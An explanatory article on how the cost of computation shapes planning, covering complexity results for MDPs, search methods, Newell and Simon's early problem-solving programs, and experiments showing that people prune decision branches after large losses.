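# Human planning shortcuts, the cost of computation, and what they suggest about AI systems

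## Why can no planner check every possible plan?

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance where different sequences would lead. People plan routes, meals and chess attacks; computer programs plan deliveries and the movements of robot arms. There are nearly always more possible sequences than a planner has time to examine, so planners take shortcuts, such as dropping some lines of action early, looking only a few steps ahead, or splitting a long task into parts. Herbert Simon, who worked on the problem from the 1950s, argued that people often "satisfice", meaning they accept an option once it is good enough. In a more recent approach, resource-rational analysis, researchers treat the time and effort that thinking takes as part of the planner's problem, and study whether human shortcuts are close to the best possible within those limits. AI systems also have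 too many possible plans to check, and it is an open question whether we should expect them to take the same shortcuts and make the same errors.

Calling a shortcut an error requires a standard for what a planner with unlimited time would choose. The usual standard is expected-utility maximization.

### Expected utility and Markov decision processes

The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of a plan is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

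EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

Suppose a commuter cares only about minutes lost. The train takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise, an average of 24, while the bus always takes 27. A commuter who maximizes expected utility takes the train, although the bus would be quicker one day in ten. An agent departs from expected-utility maximization when it chooses a plan that is worse, by its own values and beliefs, than another plan open to it. Taking the bus is therefore a departure even on a day when the train is slow, and a commuter who takes the train that day has just had bad luck.

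For choices that follow one another, the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a cost for each step (other writers use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. In 1957 Richard Bellman showed that the value of each state under the best policy satisfies

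V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ ranges over the possible next states, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, for the action that makes this total largest. A planner that already has the values V doesn't need to look further ahead, because it can choose the action that attains the maximum.

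### How fast the possibilities multiply

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave volunteers a small planning problem. Six boxes on a screen stood for six states. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and each move brought a fixed gain or loss. Volunteers tried to earn as much as possible in a sequence of two to eight moves. The possible moves from any box form a decision tree, which splits in two at every step. With b options at each step (the branching factor) and d steps, there are b^d sequences, so this task has 8 possible sequences of three moves and 256 of eight.

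Chess players have a little over thirty moves to choose from on each turn. At thirty moves per turn, there are 900 possible sequences of two plies (a ply is one move by one player), 729 million of six plies, and about 3.5 × 10^29 of twenty plies, or ten moves by each player. A machine that checked a billion sequences a second would need about eleven trillion years to check all the twenty-ply sequences.

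Chance increases the number of possible plans, because a good plan then has to cover each possible outcome. Suppose a planner chooses between two actions at each step, and each action can have two outcomes. A three-step plan then includes one choice for the first step, two for the second and four for the third, depending on the earlier outcomes. Those seven binary choices allow 128 plans, compared with 8 if each action had only one outcome. With eight steps, there are 2^255 plans, or roughly 6 × 10^76.

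These counts overstate the difficulty in one respect. Many sequences pass through the same state, and Bellman's equation lets a planner work out the value of that state once and reuse it. In the six-box task, one can find the best last move from every box, use those results to find the best last two moves, and so on. Six boxes, eight stages and two keys make 96 small sums, compared with 510 moves in the full eight-step tree. This method, called dynamic programming, works whenever the planner has the time and memory for a table with an entry for each state. Chess has far too many positions for such a table, and everyday life has too many possible situations. A situation with ten independent yes-or-no features has 1,024 states, and one with a hundred has about 1.3 × 10^30. Bellman called this problem the curse of dimensionality. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition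 to Minimize Planning Costs*, list three causes: a more distant future, a larger state space and greater uncertainty.

### What complexity theory proves

Dynamic programming is faster than listing every sequence, and some other method may be faster still. Complexity theory addresses this possibility by studying how the minimum time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. Theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. These problems make up the class P.

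Whether a planning problem can be solved in polynomial time (the class P) depends on how it is described. It can if the description lists every state and every transition probability. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy for a Markov decision process described this way is among the hardest problems in P, so spreading the work over many processors most likely brings no dramatic gain. One way to solve it is linear programming, which maximizes a sum subject to linear constraints. The planner treats the value of each state as an unknown and writes one inequality for each pair of state and action.

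For decades, this guarantee still allowed the number of arithmetic steps to grow with the number of digits in the probabilities and rewards. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling noted that a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, one without that dependence, would give one for MDPs too. OpenAI released such an algorithm in November 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports it, along with a polynomial-time method for finding optimal strategies in two-player games of chance where both sides see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers are also still developing faster exact methods, as in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026).

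None of this helps when the list of states is too long to write down. People and programs usually describe a situation by its features and how each action changes them, and a page of such rules can represent more states than any computer could store. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) reports a result for planners that always see the current state and must reach a goal with some required probability. Deciding whether an adequate plan exists is EXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems have been proved unsolvable in polynomial time, so this one is too, without relying on any unproved assumption. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* likewise says that the best policy for very succinctly described systems provably cannot be found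 in polynomial time.

If the plan has to finish within a polynomial number of steps, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Nearly all theorists believe that such problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved it. Removing chance does not help much. A theorem in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) shows that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete even for simple planning languages in which the result of every action is predictable.

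Hidden information has a similar effect, even when every state is listed. An agent that cannot see its state has to act on the whole history of what it has seen and done, and possible histories multiply just as sequences do. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the partly observed problem is PSPACE-complete. With no observations at all, it is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. They also showed that, in the partly observed case, even unlimited computation beforehand would most likely not let an agent carry out the best policy with modest time and memory at each step.

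Liu (2026) shows in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that even a single decision can be too hard to compute. An agent sees one signal about the hidden state of the world and must pick the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent knows the process that produces the signal, as an investor might understand how a firm's condition, its accounts and its auditors produce a public statement. The lists of states and actions are short and fixed, but the agent still needs the probability of the signal in each state. When the process is complicated, working this out can mean counting the random cases that would have produced the signal. Liu proves that no polynomial-time rule always picks the best action, unless one action is best in every state. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, a class of problems about whether most of an enormous set of cases pass some test.

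### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Apart from the EXP result, these conclusions rest on assumptions such as P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP was still unproved on 25 November 2026, when Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off.

A more practical reservation is that the theorems concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in practice. For example, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling recount that a standard version of the simplex method for linear programming can take exponentially many steps on specially built problems, yet does well in practice, and that in 1995 practitioners preferred it to the methods with polynomial guarantees. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which rules out a polynomial bound for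 any simplex method that only moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, sees little practical relevance in this, because the smallest counterexample in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions and real solvers do not stick to exact corners. For instance, they perturb the numbers slightly, which restores a polynomial bound.

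A theoretical speedup can also make no difference in practice. Researchers long assumed that solving 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, takes time that grows like 2^(cn) in the number of variables n, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted this exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, though still much faster than any polynomial. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the complexity theorists' blog Computational Complexity, gives the bound. "NP-hard" therefore does not mean "takes fully exponential time". But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer.

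Accepting a nearly best choice does not necessarily make planning easy either. Liu required only a fixed share of the best expected payoff. If the guarantee must hold after every possible signal, and P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee more than the agent could get by ignoring the signal and always taking the same action. Sampling works if the agent needs only a good average result with high confidence and the number of possible signals is not too large. The agent simulates the process many times and picks the action that did best in the simulated cases that match the signal it saw. A planner that can tolerate occasional failures may therefore do well on problems where no planner can guarantee success every time.

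### Searching part of the tree

A planner that cannot calculate a value for every state can still search the part of the decision tree nearest its current state. The basic step is node expansion, which means working out the value of a possible future state and adding that state's successors to the tree. Search methods differ mainly in which node they expand next.

Breadth-first search checks every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. When all steps are the same length, it finds a shortest path, but it has to store every state at the edge of the search. Depth-first search follows one sequence to its end, then backs up to the last untried option. It needs little memory but can spend a long time in a useless region. Best-first search expands whichever state looks most promising. Its best-known form, A*, ranks states by their distance from the start plus an optimistic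 estimate of the distance still to go. On a small example grid from Correa and colleagues, breadth-first search visited 49 squares on the way to the goal, while A* visited 28, using the number of rows and columns still to cross as its estimate.

In a game, the planner must also allow for an opponent who wants the opposite outcome. Minimax backup does this by passing values back from the end of the decision tree, taking the highest value where the planner moves and the lowest where the opponent moves. Suppose move A allows replies that leave the planner with 3 or 9, and move B allows replies that leave 5 or 6. The opponent would choose the lower number each time, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 5, and the planner plays B. A planner that had examined B first could have dropped A on seeing the 3, without looking at the 9. This kind of pruning is safe because it cannot change the choice. But Huys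 and colleagues point out that methods with such guarantees still take a lot of computation and rely on information that is rarely available.

Search in chess almost never reaches the end of the game, so a planner searches to a limited depth and estimates how good the positions there are. An evaluation function makes this estimate quickly, for example by counting the pieces each side has left. This method is called truncated lookahead, and it uses these estimates instead of searching further.

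All of this is model-based choice, in which the agent simulates the consequences of its actions. Model-free choice does without simulation. The agent stores a value Q for each action in each state, and after each experience it moves that value a little towards what actually followed. One such rule, SARSA, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets how fast the agent learns. Choosing then costs almost nothing, because the agent only compares stored numbers. The drawback is slow adjustment. A driver who hears that a bridge has closed can work out another route from a map at once, whereas the stored value of the bridge route falls only after the driver has met the barrier. Huys and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to their volunteers' choices. A model of tree search that could stop early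 beat SARSA by 314 points on a version of the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes a model for extra parameters. That is a very large margin, and strong evidence that people were searching in that task, however imperfectly.

### Worse plans, contradictory preferences and abandoned plans

People use "irrational" for several failings with different causes. One is choosing a plan worse than the best available. This is the departure from expected-utility maximization defined above, and it assumes the agent has settled values for measuring the loss.

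Someone with contradictory preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, has no best plan to find, because no numbers satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). Starting with A, they would pay a little to exchange it for C, a little more to exchange C for B, and more again to get A back.

An agent can also abandon a plan without having learned anything new. A person offered £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31 may choose the £110, but then take the £100 when the thirtieth day comes. Each choice may be the best one given the person's preferences at the time, but those preferences have changed in between.

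A planning shortcut can lead to a worse plan without either of these other failings. On half the trials in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, volunteers had to enter their whole sequence before making any move, so they could not go back on the plan. A volunteer who stopped considering a branch after seeing a loss of 70, and so missed a larger gain beyond it, chose a worse sequence despite preferring more money to less throughout.

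The distinction is less clear for planners that search again after every move. A chess player who looks three plies ahead before each move may drop the original plan even if the opponent replied as expected, because the new search reaches a position that the old one did not. The player has observed nothing surprising but has completed a new calculation. An agent that could compute everything instantly would have had the result from the start, so it could not be new information for that agent. But when calculations take time, it seems reasonable to count their results as new information, in which case the change of plan is not inconsistent.

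## How did the first computer models of human problem solving handle large search spaces?

One way to cope with too many options is to stop before seeing them all. Economists in the 1950s commonly assumed that a rational person maximizes expected utility. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make the necessary calculations in any complex choice. He proposed a simpler rule, in which a person divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that is good enough. Psychologists call the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the aspiration level. Simon later called this way of choosing satisficing.

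One of his examples is the sale of a house. A seller who has settled on $15,000 accepts the first offer that reaches it. It may seem irrational to treat $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good, but a seller often has to accept or refuse one offer before the next arrives, and so never compares the two. The harder question is what price to hold out for. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on day i, written d(i), is what the seller can expect from refusing that day's offers and choosing well afterwards:

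d(i) = expected sale price, given no sale on day i and the best acceptance prices from then on

Suppose a seller has three days, must sell on the third, and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $21,000. The third day's offer is worth $16,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. The second day is then worth $21,000 a third of the time and $16,000 otherwise, or about $17,700 on average, so the seller should refuse anything below that on the first day. This method works backward from the last day, as dynamic programming does, and requires the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon expected a real seller to start by holding out for a high price and adjust it as offers came in. More generally, he suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, which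 tends to end a long search.

Simon also considered weighing an option's payoff against the effort of finding it, which would determine how long it is best to keep searching. He set the idea aside because people generally do not know how much effort the search takes.

In chess, satisficing means looking for a good move rather than the best one, such as a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. He estimated that sixteen plies allow about 10^24 legal sequences, and found he could examine fewer than 100 of them in each position. This was one person's rough trial, but it shows how many sequences a player might skip.

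A search needs an order for examining options as well as a rule for stopping. Simon admitted that he had no theory of that order, which largely determines whether a search through 10^24 sequences finds a satisfactory one. The programs he wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, of the RAND Corporation, had to specify this order exactly.

### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist, the first program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, searched for proofs in symbolic logic. A proof is a sequence of steps from axioms to a theorem, and the rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which are useful. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presented the program as a theory of how people solve such problems.

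The Logic Theorist kept its search small mainly by working backwards. If it had to prove B and already knew that A implies B, it tried to prove A instead. If it had to prove "a implies c" and knew "a implies b", it tried to prove "b implies c". For the theorem "p implies p", one backward step led to proving p by itself, which cannot be done because p can be false. Another step used the known theorem "p implies (p or p)" and left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, which is an axiom. The program also compared the form of each stored theorem with that of the target, and attempted substitutions in only about a tenth of the stored theorems.

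Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. They estimated that the main exhaustive search method they considered would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to prove some of the same theorems. In "Human Problem Solving", a 1971 article based on the last chapter of their 1972 book of the same name, Simon and Newell wrote that the program searched trees of about fifty branches for its harder proofs.

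The program's performance depended heavily on which theorems it had in memory. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about 10 seconds with all the earlier theorems, took 15 minutes with the axioms and one helpful theorem, and failed with only the axioms. Extra theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems, because they led to so many dead ends, but about 15 minutes with only the axioms and one other theorem. Newell and colleagues pointed out that people also depend on hints and on the order in which they meet problems.

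### Means-ends analysis

The Logic Theorist's methods suited only logic and came largely from its designers' introspection. For the next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), the three researchers asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud and tried to reproduce what the students did. They described the result in the magazine Computers and Automation (1959).

Its main heuristic (a rule of thumb that often helps but guarantees nothing) was means-ends analysis. They illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the goal is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and a telephone call will tell the shop what the parent needs. The program followed the same pattern in four steps:

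1. Compare the current state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. Pick the most important difference, using a ranking supplied in advance.
3. Find an operator, meaning an action that changes one state into another, that reduces this difference.
4. If the operator can be used now, use it and return to step 1. Otherwise, make the conditions it requires a new subgoal and apply the same steps to that.

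GPS also dropped a subgoal if the difference it addressed was no easier to reduce than the one that had led to it, which helped keep the program from looping.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how the subgoals produce a plan. Three disks (large, medium and small) sit in a pile on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the pile to peg C, using peg B as a spare, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ranking the differences by disk size makes sense because the large disk is the hardest to move.

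The most important difference at the start is therefore that the large disk is on A instead of C. The operator "move the large disk to C" removes this difference, but it requires the other two disks to be on B. So the planner sets the subgoal of moving the medium disk to B. That requires the small disk to be off both A and B, so it must go to C. The planner can make this move immediately, so it becomes the first move.

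| Move | Disk | From | To | Subgoal behind the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A | C | Free the medium disk and keep B open for it |
| 2 | Medium | A | B | Uncover the large disk |
| 3 | Small | C | B | Clear C for the large disk |
| 4 | Large | A | C | Put the large disk in its final place |
| 5 | Small | B | A | Free the medium disk and keep C open for it |
| 6 | Medium | B | C | Put the medium disk in its final place |
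| 7 | Small | A | C | Put the small disk in its final place |

Seven moves is the fewest possible, and the planner found them without comparing alternative sequences.

### Detours

A cruder planner that uses hill climbing, which means always moving in whatever direction looks like progress, would get stuck on the same puzzle. Suppose it counts the disks on peg C and rejects any move that lowers the count. After the second move, the small disk is on C, the medium on B and the large on A. The only useful move now takes the small disk off C, which lowers the count from one to zero, so the planner rejects it. Means-ends analysis allows this move because the small disk violates a condition for moving the large one, so removing it becomes a subgoal.

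Other problems require detours that are harder to justify in this way. In one river-crossing puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. In the shortest solution, the boat brings back one person on every return trip except the third, when it must bring back two. A planner that judges moves by how many people are across will rate that trip poorly, even though the only other legal move undoes the previous one.

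Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged in Computers and Automation that means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so they gave GPS a planning method. The program removed some details from a problem, solved the simplified version, and used that solution as an outline for the full one. In logic, for example, it ignored the order of the symbols and the difference between "and", "or" and "implies". Planning can make the search much smaller. With ten options at each step, a nine-step problem has a billion possible sequences, while three separate three-step problems have 3,000 in total.

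The outline may be impossible to carry out once the details are added back. In their worked example, the first outline failed and the second succeeded. They counted the time lost on such failures against the method but still judged it very powerful. More recent models of subgoal choice calculate which intermediate states save a planner the most work.

### Comparing the programs with people

A program can solve a problem in a different way than people do. To check for this, the researchers recorded what people said while working on a problem and compared this record, called a protocol, with the list of goals and methods that the program printed as it ran. Where the two differed, they changed the program.

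Simon and Newell also studied the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and the solver is told that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Simon and Newell noted that many people solve the puzzle within ten minutes, although trying assignments at five a minute would take about a month. People also fill in the letters in roughly the same order, starting with T, then E and R. Always working on the column with the fewest unknowns produces this order. The last column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 with 1 to carry. In the second column, O plus E gives O again, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9.

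The match supports the idea that people work on one thing at a time and avoid holding many guesses in memory. But it is weak evidence for anything more detailed, because any solver who used the arithmetic sensibly would follow much the same order. Simon and Newell accepted this, arguing that when people adapt well to a task, their behaviour mostly reflects the structure of the task, and the mind's limits show only under strain.

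Chess was a difficult case for the early models. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, had studied how players think while choosing a move. Every player he studied followed one narrow line of moves until they reached a position they could judge, then returned to the position on the board and started on another line. De Groot called this progressive deepening. The players did not build a broad tree of possibilities.

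Simon and Newell argued that people use progressive deepening because their memory is limited. MATER, a chess program that looked for forced checkmates, kept a list of the positions it had reached and used a form of best-first search, which appeared to be much more efficient than progressive deepening. But a person can hold only about seven items in short-term memory and needs five to ten seconds to store each new one in long-term memory, so keeping such a list would take too long. The explanation also fits other tasks. When people can see their current position on paper, they usually continue from it and return to an earlier one only when they are in serious trouble. Simon and Newell thought that a system with faster storage might search quite differently, so people's use of progressive deepening is little reason to expect it in computers.

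Protocols could also show where the neat account of means-ends analysis fails. In *Tower-Noticing Triggers Strategy-Change in the Tower of Hanoi*, Ruiz and Newell (1989) found that people begin the puzzle with guided trial and error and acquire the systematic strategy later. Two of the people they studied acquired it after noticing that the pile contains smaller towers they could move as units. A third never acquired it and did not use the smaller towers. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but the finding suggests that the orderly subgoals in the table above describe someone who has already learned the puzzle.

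### Verbal reports and hand-picked heuristics

Thinking aloud may leave out steps that a person cannot put into words, and talking may change how the person thinks. Newell and colleagues replied that speech during a task is behaviour, just like marking an answer on a test. They did not rely on asking people to theorize about their own minds. Their reply defends the recordings as data, but they acknowledged that inferring hidden steps from words is still uncertain. A researcher can check exactly how a program's printed record relates to its internal process, but cannot do this for a person. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) recounts that researchers gave up inferring strategies from think-aloud recordings as the whole approach declined in the early 1990s. Some experimenters now record planning as mouse clicks instead.

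Critics also complained that the theory explained how people search once they have represented a problem in a certain way, but explained little about how they arrive at that representation. Anderson (1993) notes that Newell and Simon typically used "state" to mean the solver's internal coding of a situation, so a great deal depends on the representation. Simon and Newell gave the example of an organizer who wants to pair 109 players in a knockout tennis tournament so that it requires the fewest matches. Searching through possible draws is hopeless, but every match eliminates one player, so any draw takes 108 matches. They conceded that they had only fragmentary ideas about how people find such representations. But they rejected the claim that nothing difficult remains afterwards, because people who have solved one chess problem or letter puzzle still find the next one hard.

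The researchers also chose the heuristics. They gave GPS its ranking of differences and a table showing which operators affected which differences, although they thought a program could work out the table for itself. The main argument for these choices was that they worked. Newell and colleagues knew that two systems can produce the same result by different processes, but they argued that when the only rival is exhaustive search, a fully specified mechanism that solves the problems is strong evidence of how people solve them. This was reasonable in 1958, but the argument becomes weaker with every other program that solves the same problems. It also does not explain why people should use one heuristic when another might find the answer with less work.

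## Do people stop considering a branch once it looks bad?

A planner can drop a branch of the decision tree after proving that it cannot affect the choice, or simply because it looks bad. The second method saves more work, but the planner may miss the best plan. Experiments since 2012 suggest that people drop branches that look bad, even when doing so loses them money.

### Pruning that cannot change the move

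The standard safe method for two-player games is alpha-beta pruning. Newell, Shaw and Simon described pruning of this sort in 1958, and John McCarthy's group at MIT had the idea earlier. The program keeps two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the score the planner can already guarantee, and beta is the highest score the opponent has to allow. The program stops searching a branch once it finds that the branch is worth no more than alpha or no less than beta, because one of the players has no reason to enter it.

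*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives a small example of a cut made with beta. The planner moves, the opponent replies, and the planner moves again. One reply leaves the planner a choice between 5 and 4, so that reply is worth 5. The program then finds that the other reply would let the planner reach 6. The opponent will prefer to concede 5, so the program can skip everything else that follows the other reply.

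The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it always happens to try the best move first, then with W moves in every position and a depth of D plies it has to examine only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. At thirty moves per turn and six plies, that is 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. A program that knew the best move everywhere would not need to search, so real programs guess at a good order, for example by trying captures first. A bad guess costs time but never changes the value that the search returns.

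Chess programmers also tried forward pruning, which drops moves that merely look unpromising. One version keeps only the few best-looking moves in each position, and keeps fewer as the search goes deeper. Another drops a move if its immediate result is worse than the best line found so far. Such rules can throw out a sacrifice that wins the game a few moves later. Marsland judged them unreliable and advised against most of them, though he understood the appeal of shrinking the search tree so much.

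A person planning alone has no opponent whose replies rule out branches, so to drop a branch safely they need to know an upper limit on what it could still yield. Suppose no move can gain more than 140. A branch with a total of −140 and one move left will end at 0 at best, so a planner who already has a plan worth 20 can drop it. With four moves left, the same branch could still end at 420, so the limit is of little use.

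### The experiment with large losses

Huys and colleagues designed their six-box task to find out whether people prune without such a guarantee. Their 46 volunteers first learned which boxes led where, and had to reach a target box in nine trials out of ten before continuing. Each move then gained 140 pence, gained 20, lost 20 or brought a large loss. The task differed between volunteers only in the size of the large loss, which was 70 pence for 15 of them, 100 for 16 and 140 for the other 15.

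The size of the large loss determined whether pruning cost volunteers money. With three moves to make from box 3, one route brought the large loss, then a loss of 20, then the gain of 140. Another route involved only small amounts and lost 20 in total. With a large loss of 140, the two routes came out equal, and volunteers in that group always had an equally good sequence that avoided large losses. With a large loss of 70, the first route gained 50 in total, so a volunteer who refused to look past the large loss ended up 70 pence worse off.

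Volunteers in the 140 group reliably took the route without the large loss. When the loss was small enough to be worth taking, volunteers took it on this three-move problem. But when the same problem came up two moves into a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed it.

To test whether pruning explained these choices, Huys and colleagues used a variant of Bellman's equation:

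Q(a, s) = R(a, s) + (1 − g) max over a′ of Q(a′, s′)

Q is again the value of an action and R the immediate gain or loss. The new number, g, is the probability that the planner stops thinking at that point and counts all later gains and losses as zero. It has one value after a large loss and another after any other move. If both values are zero, the equation describes full lookahead. Because people's choices vary, the model treats the action with the higher Q as more likely to be chosen, but not certain.

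Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, fitted this equation to people in a pilot study of a similar task. They estimated g at 0.45 after large losses and 0.20 elsewhere, and noted that Huys and colleagues had found comparable values. With these numbers, a two-move problem is enough to show how pruning goes wrong. Suppose the planner can press left or right, twice:

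| Keys | First move | Second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | −100 | +140 | +40 |
| Left, right | −100 | −20 | −120 |
| Right, left | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Right, right | −20 | −20 | −40 |

Full lookahead gives left a value of 40 and right a value of 0, so the planner should start with left. The pruning model gives

Q(left) = −100 + 0.55 × 140 = −23

Q(right) = −20 + 0.80 × 20 = −4

and now right looks better. A planner who follows these values ends with nothing instead of 40. General short-sightedness would not have caused this mistake. If g were 0.20 after every move, left would be worth −100 + 0.80 × 140 = 12, still ahead of right.

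### How well the models fitted

In 77% of choices, the full-lookahead model gave the higher value to the action the volunteer took. Guessing would match 50% of choices, and the best model matched 91%. Huys and colleagues started from full lookahead and first added a single stopping rate for all moves, which improved the fit. Allowing a separate rate after large losses improved the fit again, by enough to justify the extra parameter, and this is the main evidence for pruning. In the best model, the stopping rate was higher after large losses than after other moves for 40 of the 46 volunteers.

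The last addition had nothing to do with pruning. Moving from box 6 to box 1 lost 20 pence but opened the way to the gain of 140, and volunteers rightly made this move about 90% of the time when they had another move left. They still made it about 40% of the time when it was their final move and could only lose them money. Box 1 seems to have become attractive in itself because it had so often led to money. The rise from 77% to 91% therefore reflects this attraction and general short-sightedness as well as pruning. Both percentages describe the choices used to fit the models, so they don't show how well either model would predict new choices.

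Loss aversion is a rival explanation. People often mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, and in a single choice this can look exactly like pruning. In the example above, a planner who ignores the gain of 140 values the left-hand route at −100, and so does one who considers the whole route but feels the loss of 100 as if it were 240. The two explanations predict different choices in other cases, such as when the large loss comes on the last move. There are then no later moves to ignore, so only loss aversion makes the route look worse than it is.

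Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that gave each of the four amounts its own weight. Volunteers seemed to mind large losses about 1.4 times as much as they valued large gains, but a separate stopping rate after large losses still improved the fit. Adding the weights to the best model didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

Later data make the separation look less clean. In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) repeated the task and also found pruning, but this time the best model included separate weights. It weighted the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss, the reverse of loss aversion. Because the model attributes much of the avoidance to pruning, it has to give fairly little weight to the losses people did accept. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge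 that the task does not fully separate pruning from an appetite for risk, and suggest measuring that appetite independently.

### Is the pruning a reflex?

Huys and colleagues call this pruning "Pavlovian", meaning that the loss triggers it automatically, whatever the consequences. They compare it to the behavior of pigeons that have learned that a light predicts food. The pigeons keep pecking at the light even when the experimenter withholds the food every time they peck.

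The evidence that pruning is a reflex comes from comparing the three groups. If people pruned only where it was harmless, the stopping rate after large losses should have been highest in the 140 group and lowest in the 70 group. Huys and colleagues found no such difference, even though volunteers in the 70 group lost the most income to pruning. A model with separate rates for each group did worse after a penalty for its added complexity. The same rates reproduced the behaviour of all three groups, including the 140 group's more frequent avoidance of large losses, because a loss of 140 is harder to make up than a loss of 70.

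People avoided losses more when the losses lay deeper in the tree. Huys and colleagues showed that fixed stopping rates can produce this pattern with the gains and losses in their task, although they would not do so in every task. The pattern therefore need not be a deliberate response to a harder problem.

This is good evidence that volunteers did not tune their pruning to the task, but weaker evidence that they could not. Each person saw only one size of large loss, in a 90-minute session, and modest differences can go undetected in groups of about 15 people. A fixed pruning habit could also be reasonable if large losses outside the laboratory are seldom followed by large gains. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) derives human-like pruning from a planner that weighs the benefit of each further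 step of search against the time it takes, so pruning need not be a reflex.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people would stop pruning after seeing a better answer. They generated 800 networks of six boxes, where pruning helped in half and hurt in the other half, and gave 177 people 15 seconds to enter each eight-move path. Nobody played the same network twice. Players were arranged in chains of eight, and before choosing, each watched the previous player's solution and saw its score. In half of the chains, the second player was a program with the opposite bias to people. Its stopping rate was 0.05 after large losses and 0.50 elsewhere.

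On networks where pruning lowered scores, the player straight after the program scored about 31 points more than the player in the same position in an all-human chain. The next player had a much smaller advantage, and later players had none. People copied about 17% fewer moves from the program than from human solutions with the same score, although they didn't know which players were human. In the all-human chains, players also copied slightly less from solutions with more large losses. The time limit may have encouraged pruning, but the result suggests that the habit doesn't depend on practising one particular map.

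### Pruning and depression

In 2012, Huys and colleagues also reported that, among healthy volunteers with mild symptoms of low mood, those with more symptoms pruned more after large losses. The finding interested psychiatrists because of an earlier theory by Peter Dayan and Quentin Huys that the brain chemical serotonin helps people break off unpleasant trains of thought. On this theory, people at risk of depression rely heavily on such pruning, and when it fails during a depressive episode, they dwell on bad outcomes and come to see the world as worse than it is.

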